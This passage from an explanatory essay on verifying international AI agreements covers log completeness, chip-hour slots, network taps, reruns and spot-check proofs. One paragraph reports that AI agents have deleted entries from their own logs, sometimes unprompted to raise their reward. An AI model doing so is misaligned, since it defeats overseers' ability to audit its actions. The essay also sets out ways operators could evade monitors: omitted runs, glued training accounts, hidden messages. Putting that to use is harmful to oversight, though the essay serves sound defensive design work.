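The verifier could tolerate some failures. With a limit of 17 a month, it would wrongly accuse this operator only about once in 16 years. But an operator with perfect storage could use the same allowance to withhold 0.1 per cent of its records and claim they were lost. In a log of a million entries a day, it could hide 1,000 forbidden records daily, and its monthly results would look exactly like the honest operator's.

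The lost records could also be those of the largest jobs. The ten forbidden jobs in the earlier example used 48,000 chip-hours a day but made up only 0.001 per cent of the entries. If the operator lost the records of all ten every day, 300 daily draws that were equally likely to pick any entry would hit one of them about once in 11 months. The agreement should therefore set the tolerance for lost records in chip-hours, well below the amount that would matter.

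Computational checks raise the same problem. At Song's default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation for a response and still pass. Song chose these settings because realistic cheats, such as swapping in a cheaper model, corrupt nearly all of the computation. Lowering the threshold for skipped computation to 10 per cent requires 2,073 samples instead of 315.

Making the operator declare its losses before the draw is much safer. Shortly before the parties generate the seed, the operator would rehash its archive and publish a list of the entries it can't open. At 10 million actions a day, a month of 10-kilobyte records comes to 3 terabytes, which takes less than an hour to read at 1 gigabyte a second. Publishing the list first prevents the operator from seeing which entries the verifier draws and then claiming to have lost the ones it wants to hide. If an undeclared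 record is missing, the only innocent explanation is damage since the list was published, so the tolerance for such losses can be close to zero.

A guilty operator could still put its forbidden jobs on the list of declared losses. But the verifier would know the exact number of losses, rather than estimating it from a sample, and could compare their times and chips with outside evidence. Declared losses also need a cap, which can be low because backups are cheap. If three copies each independently lose 0.1 per cent of records, about one record in a billion will be lost from all three. At 30 million records a month, that is one loss in almost three years. Fires and lost salt keys can destroy many records at once, but those losses would not be limited to one project.

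### How long to keep records

Random draws require records to be kept for only a few months, but an informant may come forward years later, and inspection software may also improve. Cankaya regards better software as an advantage of checking old records, because a cheater has to anticipate what future software will detect. The operator will object that an archive kept for years is a constant target for thieves.

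Storage is a minor obstacle for text, since the 3 terabytes a month above come to about 37 terabytes a year. Training data take up much more space. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that a snapshot of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 training steps takes 81 terabytes. To answer challenges about older steps, the operator would have to keep every snapshot or recompute the missing ones from occasional checkpoints.

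Because a record can't be checked on its own, Alimoğlu requires the logging party to keep the input, the output, the context (such as the model version) and the rules of the check. Losing any one of them makes a challenge impossible. For an exact rerun, Cankaya adds details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. Without these requirements, an operator could make years of records uncheckable by deleting an old version of its software.

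The retention period should start when the operator publishes the commitment, as in Alimoğlu's protocol, so that both sides know when each entry expires. If someone challenges an entry before it expires, the operator should keep the entry until the case is closed.

### Refusing on security grounds

An operator may say that a record is too sensitive to open even in the sealed room. Allowing even a few refusals would badly weaken the sample. In the earlier example, 150 draws had a 95 per cent chance of finding a project that used 2 per cent of the computing time. If the operator could refuse three draws a month without giving a reason, and used the refusals on that project, the chance would fall to about 35 per cent.

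An operator that refuses to open a record should therefore still have to open it, but in a different way. The operator could register sensitive categories before the draw, as it does with losses, and the agreement could set a stricter procedure for them. The operator might open only the header and selected fields at first, or provide a zero-knowledge proof about them. For the most sensitive records, the parties could destroy the clusters' memory afterwards. If the operator rejects every option, the agreement should treat this as a failed challenge.

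### Escalation

Cankaya leaves the steps of an investigation out of the draft because they are partly political, but cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

The parties could first repeat the check on spare hardware, which would resolve many faults and reveal nothing new. They could then open the neighbouring actions and other jobs from the same project. If doubt remained, a few inspectors from both sides and a neutral state could read the disputed record together. Each step exposes more of the operator's work than the last, so the verifier should need a documented failure to start the process and an unresolved result to move to the next step.

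The process also needs a deadline and a default outcome for cases still unresolved by then. If these cases counted as clean, a guilty operator would stall, but if they counted as violations, a hostile verifier could frame the operator by making its own cluster fail. The default should therefore depend on who could have caused the failure. The operator should lose if it can't explain a missing or wrong record, because only the operator can cause either problem and the splitters let all three clusters see what arrived. It should also lose if it can't explain a rerun that all three clusters, including its own, agree does not match. When the clusters disagree, either side may be responsible, so the parties should replace the equipment and check the same record again until they have a verdict.

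## Whether the log is complete and true

A commitment proves only that a record has not changed since the commitment was published, so a dishonest operator can still leave work out of the log or record it falsely.

Suppose an engineer starts an agent from a terminal not connected to the logging software. The agent uses 64 chips for three and a half hours to test a forbidden training method. The run has no leaf in the tree, so the verifier cannot challenge it. Alternatively, the engineer could give the logger the transcript of an ordinary customer-service job, and the hashes would match if the verifier challenged that entry.

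*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that signatures, hash chains and checkpoints cannot show whether an operator left an action out of the log. An operator who omits an action hands over the same entries, with the same checkpoint computed from them, as an honest operator whose agent never took that action, so the verifier cannot distinguish the two cases. The paper also cites a test with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that an agent's software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

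Agents can also leave things out of the log against their operator's wishes. According to *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), agents have deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and unprompted when this raised their reward. Even an honest operator should therefore keep the logger out of the agents' reach.

A log can also include every action but too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, meaning whether an action appears, from fidelity, meaning whether enough detail survives to reconstruct it. A log that records a database call but omits the query covers the call but has poor fidelity. The fixed list of fields in each record largely solves the fidelity problem because the checker can see when a field is empty. Coverage is harder to check because a missing action has no record to open.

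### Sequence numbers and slots

If the logger numbers its records, removing record 5 leaves a gap between 4 and 6. But a run that never reached the logger has no number, so it leaves no gap. Sequence numbers help with completeness only if an action cannot happen without one. For example, a gateway could issue each agent a number together with the password it needs to reach the chips. Someone would then have to check that agents cannot reach the chips any other way.

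*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting the counter in the chips themselves. Each chip would sign a certificate for every workload and securely store the number of certificates issued. To read the count, the verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip includes that number in its signed answer so the operator cannot replay an old one. If a chip has issued 412 certificates and the operator produces 411, one workload is missing. However, Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand a determined state. They estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

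Another approach is to log time on chips instead of actions, with one leaf, or slot, for every chip in every hour. Like the empty leaves for North Korean map points, a slot in which nothing ran would contain a commitment to "idle". One of the slots for the bank's job would look like this:

```
chip 48,211, 14 March, 02:00 to 03:00
  02:00 to 02:10   idle
  02:10 to 03:00   job 612,407
```

A data centre with 100,000 chips would need 2.4 million slots a day. Their hashes take up 77 megabytes, and each proof needs at most 22 hashes. The operator cannot drop a slot, because both sides know how many there should be. The operator needs no dummy records, since the number of slots is the same on busy and quiet days. Drawing slots with equal odds samples by computing time, so the tree doesn't need to store chip-hour totals.

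The slots and the job records can be checked against each other. If the verifier draws the slot above, the operator must also open job 612,407, and its header must list chip 48,211 at that time. The checker can also start from the job, which used 64 chips and overlapped four hourly slots on each. The job should therefore appear in 256 slots, and the checker can open a few of them.

Some chips will be broken at any time, so a slot also needs a "failed" status, which a dishonest operator could overuse. From Meta's published figures for training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or 48 a day for 100,000 chips. If each failure put one chip out of use for a day, about 0.05 per cent of slots would be marked as failed, and an operator that reported 2 per cent would need to explain the excess.

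### Accounting for every chip-hour

In this invented example, a small cluster has 256 chips, which provide 1,536 chip-hours between midnight and 06:00. The operator has left the engineer's forbidden run out of the log.

| Logged activity | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a chatbot | 128 | 6 | 768 |
| Weather simulation | 64 | 6 | 384 |
| Idle | 64 | 2.5 | 160 |
| **Total logged** | | | **1,312** |
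| **Capacity** | 256 | 6 | **1,536** |
| **Unexplained** | | | **224** |

The missing 224 chip-hours equal 64 chips running for three and a half hours. If slots are mandatory, the operator cannot leave those hours blank. It could declare the chips idle, but a power meter would show that they were busy. It could claim that the chatbot used 192 chips during those hours, but then it would have to explain why the chatbot answered so few requests. Or it could invent a job, but it would need inputs and results that a rerun would reproduce.

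In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) build a full verification method on this idea. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks as much of it as possible, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain unverified for a violation to have occurred.

This argument is only as good as the estimate of how long each job should take. Baker and colleagues give a formula for it:

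```
chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)
```

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that a program achieves. It ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent but the operator's engineers have secretly reached 50 per cent, every declared job needs only four fifths of the time logged for it. In the data centre with 100,000 chips, this frees as many as 480,000 chip-hours a day for other work, ten times the significant quantity of 48,000 in the earlier example. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent and an honest operator manages only 40, a fifth of the operator's computing time looks suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the operator reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. Even so, an error of a few percentage points would be enough to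 hide a project that uses 2 per cent of the chips.

Power measurements narrow the gap only a little. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran. Even under these generous assumptions, the operator controls how much computing it gets from each unit of energy and how much power goes to overhead, while the verifier sees only the total. A meter can reveal 64 busy chips that the operator declared idle, but it may miss a small forbidden job on chips that were busy anyway. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks for finer detail in the current that a single H200 chip draws. So far, that work consists of laboratory measurements on one type of chip.

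### Comparing separate records

A forbidden job usually involves several systems. The agent's log should contain the command that started it, the scheduler's records should show which chips it received, and the network equipment should have carried its data. A job that appears in the scheduler's records but not in the agent's log is an obvious lead. But an operator that keeps all these records can remove the job from each of them, so the comparison needs at least one record the operator does not control.

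When losses are accidental, comparing logs can also show roughly how many actions are missing from all of them. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose the agent log contains 900 actions, the network log contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The network log recorded 80 per cent of the actions in the agent log, so it probably recorded about 80 per cent of all actions, which puts the total at about 1,000. The two logs together list 980, so about 20 actions are in neither.

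*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* tested this method, called capture-recapture, on agent logs. When the logs shared exact identifiers, the estimated range contained the true number about 95 per cent of the time. This fell to 19 per cent when the chance of losing a record depended on the type of action. A range based on two telemetry logs alone contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. The missing actions could be counted once there was also a record of what the agent had left behind when it finished.

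The method does worst when an operator is hiding forbidden work, because that operator will remove exactly those actions from every log it controls. It is more useful to an honest operator that wants to know how many records its software is losing, so that it can fix the problem before a challenge exposes it.

### Network taps at the boundary

The taps designed by Cankaya and colleagues would give the verifier a record that the operator does not write. A tap sits on every link between the data centre's computers and the outside world, including the company's other sites. Incoming traffic is normally encrypted, so a gateway decrypts it, and the tap intercepts it just behind the gateway, before it reaches the servers. Results take the same route in reverse. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the tap hashes the encrypted version, and the operator keeps the keys so that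 a checker can decrypt it later. A large data centre would probably need many taps, perhaps one for each group of several thousand chips.

The device first removes the easiest places to hide messages. It overwrites the free fields in each packet's header, using numbers from the coin-flip protocol where the values must be random, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals less. It then hashes the packets' contents, without the headers, in groups of an agreed size.

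Suppose each group has 150 packets of one token each, and the model gives two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The next hash begins with the remaining 40. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator must bring both prompts and both answers to the evaluation environment, where the checker rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them again. The operator therefore has to keep a table showing which parts of which answers went into each hash.

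Each side can check the other's equipment. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of all its output. The operator can recompute the hashes from its own data and confirm that the processor sends nothing else. The hashes then pass through the operator's timing device and a second splitter for the verifier, as verdicts do when they leave the sealed evaluation environment. Both sides record when each hash arrives. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but both have to trust the splitters and a few other simple optical parts.

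Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for a cluster of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. In the worst case, where every token travels in its own packet and has its own hash, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of traffic. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the bare drives for one copy of that traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. But hashing 100 packets together would reduce the hashes to 2 petabytes, and better data formats could shrink the stored traffic by orders of magnitude.

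The hashing hardware is cheap too. By their figures, a reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using 13 per cent of its circuits, which is more than the roughly 320 gigabits a second that the cluster in the example sends out. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Nobody has yet combined the parts of this design and tested them together, though stock exchanges already use similar taps to monitor trades, and other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues' own simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits a second. They say the design still needs experiments and attacks by security specialists.

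Some hidden communication would remain possible even if the device worked perfectly. Cankaya and colleagues consider it futile to try to block every bit, and argue that practically all meaningful results are too large for the slow channels that would remain. A whole model is too large, but a short description of a new training method could fit through them, just as it could fit in messages hidden in salts.

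The tap still makes the log much harder to falsify. The verifier can pick a hash and ask which log entry explains the traffic it was computed from. If the engineer's unlogged run downloaded a dataset, the operator must either show the dataset or fail the challenge. But a run that uses only data already in the building and leaves its results there produces no traffic at the boundary. Taps inside the data centre could help with such runs, but Baker and colleagues calculate that each would fill a one-terabyte drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only samples. They also say that determining from such samples whether a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

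### Faithful and unique accounts

The checker can test whether a record is true by rerunning part of the work. For a finished model, it reruns a random sample of requests and checks whether the declared model gives the logged answers. For training, it starts from one saved snapshot of the model, repeats the training up to the next snapshot, and compares the result with that snapshot.

Baker and colleagues distinguish two properties that such a check should establish. An account is faithful if running the declared workload produces the declared results, and unique if nobody could feasibly have produced that account without running the workload. A rerun tests only faithfulness, so an account can pass even if the chips actually ran a different workload.

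An operator could join parts of different training runs and present them as one run, which Baker and colleagues call a "glue-ing" attack. Everything would reproduce correctly except the joint. If the account has 1,000 segments and one joint, a random sample of 30 segments has a 3 per cent chance of including the joint. A better defence is to run a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as checking whether the model's weights suddenly jump.

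Other tests make false accounts harder to construct. The agreement could require training to start from verifiably random weights and use data in a verifiably random order, which would defeat tricks that rely on a carefully arranged sequence. The checker could also test whether each snapshot has memorized data it was just trained on, as real models do. Compute accounting also helps, because fabricating a convincing account may take many chip-hours. These tests are heuristics, and researchers have tried them only in limited experiments. Random ordering doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning, so such runs need other checks.

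A rerun of an agent transcript can check that the declared model would have written the logged commands after seeing the logged tool results, but not that the tools returned those results, since the web page or database may have changed. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that its scheme is not enough by itself for computations that use outside tools such as the internet. Hashes from a boundary tap would help, because they commit to what came in from outside at the time.

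### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

Rerunning a model on the same prompt often gives a different answer, even with identical settings, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the order of the operations can affect the rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An AI chip may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it processes at once. The differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Comparing the hash of a rerun with the hash of the logged answer can therefore make it look as if an honest operator falsified the log.

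One solution is to tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (2025) replays a model's work with the same random numbers as the original and can detect even subtle misconfigurations. It did not test speculative decoding, a common technique that drafts several tokens ahead and then confirms them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) emphasises that both computers must also pick tokens in exactly the same way. For instance, some software does not draw a random number when only one token is possible. If the checker's software draws one anyway, the two sequences of random numbers no longer line up.

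Tolerance also leaves an operator some freedom to alter outputs. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from that paper's results that a replay check reduces this freedom from about 17 bits per token to about 0.1. A big data centre produces so many tokens, however, that the remaining freedom is still significant in total.

The other solution is to remove the differences. Researchers showed in 2025 that a model gives identical results if its software always adds numbers in the same order, however many requests there are. *LLM-42*, published in January 2026, argues that this requirement is stricter than necessary. Its system generates tokens in the usual fast way, has the same model check them, and releases only those that pass. In April, the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a leading model's output fully repeatable, with what Cankaya and colleagues call "supposedly minimal"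 loss of speed.

If operators adopted such software, the checker could go back to comparing hashes, and a mismatch would be strong evidence of a false record or a fault. The software would also protect other customers, because with ordinary software an exact rerun of one request may require recreating the whole batch the chip processed, including other customers' requests.

### Spot-checking a computation

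A checker can also test an answer without repeating all the work. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, apply commitments and challenges to the inside of a single computation. A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the units that feed into it:

```
a(j) = φ( sum of w(i,j) × a(i) )
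```

Here a(j) is the activation of unit j, each a(i) is the activation of a unit i that feeds into it, w(i,j) is the weight of the connection from i to j, and φ is a fixed function. The operator puts all the activations in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier then picks a random unit in the last layer, and the operator opens its activation and those of the units that feed into it. The verifier checks that these activations satisfy the formula, picks one of the feeding units at random, and repeats the process until it reaches the input.

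Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single units at random, but this worked badly because a false computation often looks correct in the early layers. Following a path from the output back to the input catches errors that appear in later layers. In their experiments with an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, the test always distinguished models that behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge the activations failed. Producing a proof takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for zkLLM.

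The test is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. It can detect that an operator used a substantially different model, though it may miss a small change. It also reveals some of the model's weights and activations, so rival states would have to run it inside the sealed environment. The operator must also either commit to the activations during the original computation or be able to reproduce them exactly.

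The same paper describes a way to settle disputes when two computers disagree and at least one is honest. A referee repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation to find the first step where they differ, then checks only that step. This takes about 30 rounds for a computation of a billion steps. The method could help when the clusters in the sealed environment give different results, at least for disputes about arithmetic.

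### What the verifier has to trust

Every check on completeness relies on some physical barrier, because the verifier must know that the chips have no unmonitored connection to the outside. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this barrier a digital perimeter and describes four versions:

- **An air gap** cuts all remote connections. Staff carry encrypted files in and out and deliver the keys separately. This could suit a secret training project, but not a chatbot.
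- **Network verification** commits to all traffic at the boundary, as the taps do, and can add a second ring of devices around groups of chips. An operator would then have to defeat at least two devices to smuggle data out.
- **A cryptographic boundary** encrypts everything that leaves with keys from both sides. The operator can't use a newly trained model until the verifier has checked it and released its key. Customers can't wait that long for a chatbot's answer, so this version works best for finished models and experimental results.
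- **A combination** of network verification and a cryptographic boundary records all traffic and also keeps any smuggled copy unreadable.

All four require inspectors to examine the hardware inside and control who can reach it. The report also cautions that a verifier who sees everything crossing the perimeter still won't fully understand what it means. Verifiers therefore need other evidence as well, and each kind has a different weakness.

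| Evidence | What it can expose | What the verifier relies on | What may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots and compute accounting | Unlogged work on declared chips | A correct chip count and good estimates of efficiency | Projects smaller than the margin of error |
| Power meters | Busy chips declared idle | Meters that nobody has tampered with | Forbidden work on chips that were busy anyway |
| Chip certificates | Missing workloads | The chips' makers and security features | Work on chips with hidden flaws |
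| Boundary taps | Traffic that no record explains | The tapped links being the only way out | Work that stays inside or has very small results |
| Reruns | False results | A trusted cluster and complete inputs | Accounts that reproduce but never ran |
| Spot-check proofs | A substituted model | Commitments to the real model and its activations | Small changes to the model |

Slots, boundary taps and reruns look like the best combination for rival states, because none of them requires the verifier to trust the operator's AI chips. To hide a large project, an operator would have to invent a job that fills the right slots, matches the hashed traffic and passes a rerun. Small experiments could still go undetected. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

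### Sites that nobody declared

*Verification for International AI Governance* relies mainly on each state's own satellite images, intelligence work and information about the power grid to find data centres that a government has kept secret. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than search for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, then use cameras and visits to check that they stay where their owners declared them. This would also help if a state spread its training over many small sites. The difficulty is that millions of chips have already been sold without such tracking.

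The same count supports the slot system, because a complete set of slots is weak evidence of a complete log if the building contains unlisted chips. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms.

They also point out that a government planning a violation will choose the route least likely to expose it. If the log checks would catch a forbidden project 95 per cent of the time, but a secret site had only a 30 per cent chance of discovery, the government would use the secret site. Opening more log entries would not raise that 30 per cent, so the parties would do better to put the effort into tracing chips.
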